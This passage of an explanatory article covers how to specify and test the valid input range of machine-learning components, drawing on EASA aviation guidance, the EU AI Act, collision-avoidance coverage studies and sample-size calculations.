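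The difficulty is deciding what counts as one task. A test of GPT-4 on decoding shift ciphers would have shown an accuracy of about 70% if it used only the three common shifts, but about 11% at most if it used all 25 shifts in equal numbers. Measuring each shift separately would solve this problem. For a margin of 5 points at 99% confidence, that takes about 1,060 messages per shift, or 26,500 in all. But most tasks don't divide into a known list of variants, and a developer may not think of the one that fails.

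Researchers call this unevenness "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one request correctly but give a confident wrong answer to another that looks similar. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that appeared similar. Users find it hard to predict which requests a model will get wrong.

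Even a small network trained on a fully understood task can do badly on some inputs. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes networks trained to predict probabilities from a sequence of records. On ordinary sequences, their average error was less than one-thirtieth of the limit the researchers had set. On sequences constructed to be difficult, some predicted distributions were off by a total variation distance of about 0.25. This was partly because the networks had learned only an approximate version of an intermediate calculation and misjudged cases close to a cut-off.

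Deliberately varying the inputs can reveal some of these weaknesses. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) turned 100 mathematics problems into 4,473 tests by changing them in different ways and to different degrees. The amount of change a model could tolerate depended on the kind of change. All four models had trouble with conflicting instructions and with questions based on an impossible premise, but they reliably noticed when a question left out necessary information. A developer could turn findings like these into conditions of use, such as requiring another program to check for conflicting instructions first.

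Developers can rely less on a stated range when they can check the model's answers. A program can encode a decoded message again and compare the result with the original coded text, which would have caught GPT-4's line about the apocalypse. Software can also check a formal proof. No such check exists for a meeting summary or medical advice, so for those tasks developers depend more on knowing in advance where the model works.

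A measured range also applies only to the model version, instructions and tools that the developer tested. McCoy and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 seemed much better at reversing a list of words in its chat interface than through the programming interface they used for their tests. GPT-6 Astra solved three more physics problems with web search than without it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, compares testing such models to monitoring a system that keeps changing. If a provider updates the model, the invoice developer has to run the 2,000 invoices again.

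## What would a usable written statement of the valid range contain?

A usable statement would describe the inputs and conditions a component is meant for, give the evidence for each part of that range, and explain what happens outside it. Developers can already write most of this when the inputs are a few measured quantities. They can write some of it for images and text, but nobody yet has a reliable way to test whether a new image or request falls within the range when that depends on its content.

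### The objection that no specification is possible

Developers often use a trained model because they can't write a specification. For example, nobody can define a No Entry sign in terms of pixels. In aviation certification, engineers normally break the requirements for a system down into requirements for each part, but EASA (2026) says the behaviour of a model that learns from data may be hard to describe fully in this way.

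This is a good objection to writing a postcondition, the rule that connects each input to the right output, but a weaker objection to writing a precondition. The engineers who built the helicopter weight estimator couldn't write down the right weight for each flight record, but they wrote limits for all 14 flight parameters. Similarly, a team that can't define a No Entry sign can still specify the camera, the lighting and the maximum taxiing speed.

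The objection does apply when the range depends on what an input shows. If a detector is meant for "signs in readable condition", someone has to judge which signs are readable, and a program that made this judgement would probably be another learned model. EASA accepts that some conditions need to be defined by meaning, especially in computer vision, and wants experts to review them. Such a definition still helps a person choose where to install the detector, even if no program can apply it.

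### Inputs and conditions

A statement should begin with the input format and the chain of equipment and software that produces the input. In MNIST, a half-pixel offset was enough to lower accuracy. Pai's aircraft braking system has a pre-processing step that keeps operational images consistent with the training images. EASA suggests listing properties of the sensor, such as a camera's contrast or the blur that vibration causes, along with the accuracy and resolution of the data. The statement should also give units, because a value in the wrong units can pass a range check, as a wrongly scaled altitude can. EASA calls such values inliers and warns that they are hard to distinguish from good data.

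The statement also needs to name the relevant factors, give a range for each, and state any conditions that link them. Separate limits would not be enough for the braking system. Pai assumes a taxiing speed of at most 30 knots, a pilot who reacts in 3 seconds, a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, and detection from at most 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while braking, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign. At 35 knots, only 0.2 seconds remain. If a slippery surface halves the deceleration, even 30 knots is too fast, because the pilot needs 86 metres to react and stop. The speed limit therefore has to depend on the surface, and a single camera image shows neither the speed nor the grip of the tyres.

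The statement needs expected frequencies because a failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs. EASA's definition of an operational design domain (ODD) includes the distribution of each parameter as well as its range. In Pai's example, the safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign on at most 4 flights in 10,000. Pai halves this target, partly because aircraft pass two signs per flight on average. At an airport where aircraft pass ten signs, a detector that only just met the halved target at each sign would miss one on about 20 flights in 10,000, five times the limit.

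A usable statement would list known exclusions, because users may otherwise assume that anything not mentioned is allowed. EASA suggests that authorities ask developers what a system should not be used for. Each exclusion should come with a reason. For example, if a statement excludes night landings because the detector failed at night, an airline that wants to land at night needs a better detector. If night landings are excluded only because the developers had no night images, a new test might be enough.

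Factors that nobody examined belong in a separate list. If a statement doesn't mention snow, a reader can't tell whether the developers found that snow made no difference or never thought about it. The list will always be incomplete, because it can only contain factors somebody has thought of. It would have missed the details that lowered accuracy in the ImageNet replication, and it doesn't protect against "novelty" inputs, which differ in a quantity nobody listed.

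### Evidence and use

For each part of the range, developers should report the measured error and the number of samples behind it. A single average can hide a complete failure on wet-lens photographs. The sample count matters because zero errors on ten night images is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of 26%.

EASA also wants developers to calculate a limit on how much worse a model could perform in service than in development. One of its suggested formulas uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. For a VC dimension of one million and 100 million training examples, the formula gives a limit of about 23 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks. A separate test set gives a much tighter limit.

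Users also need a membership test, a program that checks whether a new input is inside the range. It should come with figures for how often it rejects inputs that belong and how often it accepts inputs that don't. An altitude check fails only when the altimeter or earlier processing fails, but learned detectors make many more mistakes. EASA describes a similar check for whole datasets, which should give a high probability to data from the intended distribution and a low one to other data. This check needs no labels, but someone still has to choose the other data.

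The statement should then explain what the component does when an input is outside the valid range. Meyer's rules allow a routine to do anything in that case, which gives a pilot nothing to rely on. Stopping is not always enough, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed. A developer should therefore specify the signal that the component sends, such as the helicopter weight estimator's "invalid" mark, and what the receiving system must do with it.

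Finally, the statement has to identify the model and data versions it covers and the events that require a new check. Retraining is one such event, even on the same data with only a new random seed. EASA's 2024 guidance avoids a harder version of this problem by ruling out models that keep learning in service. A new camera, a change in processing software, or a shift in how often each condition occurs should also trigger a check. A team can detect that shift without labels. But some changes don't show up in the inputs, as with the air-quality sensor that Lawal and colleagues studied, so the statement should also set a date for a fresh test against correct answers.

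### What authorities ask for

EASA's 2024 guidance covers much of this list, and defines two properties that a dataset should have:

- **Completeness:** the data sufficiently cover the entire ODD.
- **Representativeness:** the distribution of the data's key characteristics is similar to that of the inputs in the intended use.

The developer decides how much coverage is sufficient and writes it into the data requirements. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the range into multidimensional boxes and counting the data points in each. To check representativeness, it suggests standard statistical tests of whether each parameter follows its intended distribution. It warns that such parameters may be too superficial for images, since nobody can list every possible background.

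EASA also commissioned research on how to carry out these checks. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and reports that none of the tested methods isolates even some of them. Experts must interpret the results of all the methods carefully. The methods gave useful results for tables and images, but not for numerical representations of recorded speech.

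None of this is binding yet. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the high-risk requirements in the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal is the first step in a rulemaking task, and a second proposal is planned for 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation.

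Industry is writing its own standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. Two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019 (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The European version, ED-324, is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives target publication dates of 31 December 2026 for ED-324 and June 2027 for the supporting information and example uses.

Outside aviation, the main European requirement is Article 13 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. Providers must supply instructions that include the expected accuracy, known circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, specifications for the input data. But providers can also meet the clause on input data with other relevant information about the training, validation and test data. A provider might therefore describe a dataset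 without stating which inputs the system is for.

Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For those that fall under product safety law, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives 2 August 2028. Aircraft are covered separately, because the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law and leaves the detailed rules to be set under that law.

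### Checking coverage in a collision-avoidance system

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have tried to turn EASA's definition of completeness into a calculation. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, applied it to VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. They divided each of its five inputs into bins:

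| Input | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | 1,500 feet above to 1,500 feet below | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | 3,200 feet per minute up or down | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | 3,200 feet per minute up or down | 32 |
| Time to the closest point | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine kinds | 9 |

Multiplying the bin counts gives 55,296,000 combinations. The intruder always flew level in the simulated encounters, so Stefani and colleagues used only one bin for its vertical speed. They also used one bin for the previous advice, because it doesn't describe the positions or movements of the aircraft. That left 192,000 combinations.

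They then removed combinations that they considered unable to lead to a collision. An aircraft that climbs or descends at 3,200 feet per minute covers about 53.3 feet per second, and the study counts a vertical separation of up to 100 feet as a near collision. With t seconds left, the largest relative altitude that still matters is therefore

h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3·t) feet

At 10 seconds, this is 633 feet, so they removed larger separations. They also removed cases where the two aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations.

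A combination counts as covered if it contains at least one data point. The existing data had 1.97 million rows, which sounds like plenty:

| Combinations considered | Number | Covered | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removing harmless cases | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After removing harmless cases | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The low coverage is unsurprising, because the researchers had produced the data for other purposes. The list of 74,415 missing combinations is the useful result, because they can serve as settings for new simulations.

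Stefani and colleagues say their reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination, but this depends on large assumptions. If the intruder could also climb or descend at full speed, the limit at 10 seconds would be 1,167 feet instead of 633. The previous advice is an input to the network, so the network could be right after one kind of advice and wrong after another. Removing combinations in which the aircraft are moving apart is also risky. If a faulty network told a descending pilot to climb towards an intruder above, the dangerous encounter would begin in one of those combinations.

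Even full coverage would show only that the developers had tried each combination. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that it would not show that the network behaves correctly on each one.

### Filling a range in the wrong proportions

Data can cover nearly the whole range and still be unrepresentative. In a companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, the same group (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed relative altitudes of up to 2,800 feet in either direction. The data extended over 93% of this range and filled 90% of its 100 bins. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, whereas the intended distribution was a much broader bell curve.

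To measure the mismatch, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the intended share of data in each bin and Q the observed share, it is

D = Σ P · log(P/Q), summed over the bins

A perfect match scores 0, and the altitude data scored 1.04. Stefani and colleagues treat 0.5 or more as a failure, but EASA sets no thresholds, so they chose this limit themselves. They also had to replace each empty bin's share with one in a million, because dividing by zero would make the score infinite. An empty bin that should hold 1% of the data then adds 0.09 to the score, but it would add 0.16 if the replacement were one in a billion.

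A second measure, Cramér's V, was 0.17 for the same altitude data, which Stefani and colleagues rate as "good". This value is hard to believe. By their formula, it would mean that at most about 8% of the data would have to move to other bins to match the intended distribution, but the difference they describe is much larger.

The chi-squared test, one of the tests EASA suggests, did not help either. It rejected even the data on time to the closest point, which were almost perfectly uniform, as intended. With so many rows, the test detects differences too small to matter. It also assumes independent samples, but successive rows from one simulated encounter are closely related.

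The larger uncertainty is the intended distribution, which came from expert judgement. Stefani and colleagues note that real encounters tend to involve small differences in altitude, so the data may be closer to real traffic than the intended distribution is. Flight records would provide a better one.

### The cost of evidence

Suppose a developer describes an image component's range with six factors, such as distance and light, and divides each into five levels. There are then 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. One data point per combination gives almost no information about the error rate within each, so better evidence would require more than 15,625 data points.

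Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the error rate in a combination is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent samples would be 0.99ⁿ. This has to be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

and the developer needs 299 samples without an error. For all 15,625 combinations, that makes 4,671,875 samples. If a person needs ten seconds to label each image, the labelling alone takes about 13,000 hours.

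A plan that tests every pair of levels, but not every full combination, needs much less labelling. The levels of each factor are numbered from 0 to 4. The first two factors, a and b, take all 25 pairs of values, and the other four are the remainders when a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b are divided by 5. Every pair of levels from any two factors then occurs exactly once. With 299 samples for each of the 25 combinations, the plan needs 7,475 samples, which take about 21 hours to label. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA's guidance anticipates pairwise coverage of this kind.

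This design saves tests by covering each pair of levels in only one of the 625 full combinations that contain it. If the component always fails at night in heavy rain, the design will include a case where it fails. If it fails only at night in heavy rain at long distance, the design has a one in five chance of including all three conditions together. To conclude anything about the other 15,600 combinations, the developer has to assume that no such three-way failures exist.

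Both totals require the samples in each combination to be independent draws from the conditions that combination represents. Consecutive video frames don't meet this requirement, and neither do 299 images of the same airport if the statement is meant to cover all airports, since those images might all share a feature that makes the task easy.

The 95% confidence also applies to each combination separately. If the true error rate were exactly 1% in every combination, about 780 of the 15,625 would still pass by chance. For 95% confidence in all of them at once, a simple correction raises the requirement to 1,259 samples each, or about 19.7 million in total. For the 25-run design, the corrected total is 15,475 samples.

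A good component can also fail the test. With a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, it would make at least one error in about a quarter of the combinations. The developer could plan for this by allowing one error per combination, which takes 473 samples instead of 299.

Simulation makes it more realistic to test large numbers of samples. Testing all 76,416 combinations in the collision-avoidance study with 299 samples each would take about 22.8 million simulated cases. That may be feasible for a small network with numerical inputs, but photographs of real runways in rare weather are much harder to obtain. If a developer needs only an average over the expected mix of conditions, 299 samples in total are enough.

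### What developers can fill in today

In this table, "routine" means that developers have workable methods, even if many don't use them. "Text" means requests to a general language model.

| Item | A few measured quantities | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and processing chain | Routine | Routine | Routine |
| Factors, ranges and joint conditions | Routine | Routine for measured conditions, not for appearance | Only as named tasks |
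| Expected frequencies | Possible with operating records | Possible for measured conditions | Possible for one task, from past requests |
| Known exclusions | Routine | Routine | Routine |
| Unexamined factors | Never complete | Never complete | Never complete |
| Error and sample count for each part | Possible for a few factors | Possible for conditions that people can label or simulate | Possible for variants that people can list |
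| Membership test with error rates | Routine | Not yet possible for appearance in general | Not yet possible in general |
| Behaviour outside the range | Routine | Depends on the membership test | Depends on the membership test |
| Versions and triggers for a new check | Routine | Routine | Depends on what the model's provider discloses |

The membership test is the hardest part to write for images and text. A developer of an invoice reader can easily check that a file has the right format and is short enough for the model, but deciding whether it is an invoice of the intended kind usually takes another learned model. The developer can measure that model's errors on receipts, contracts and other documents collected for the purpose, but not on kinds of documents that nobody thought to include.
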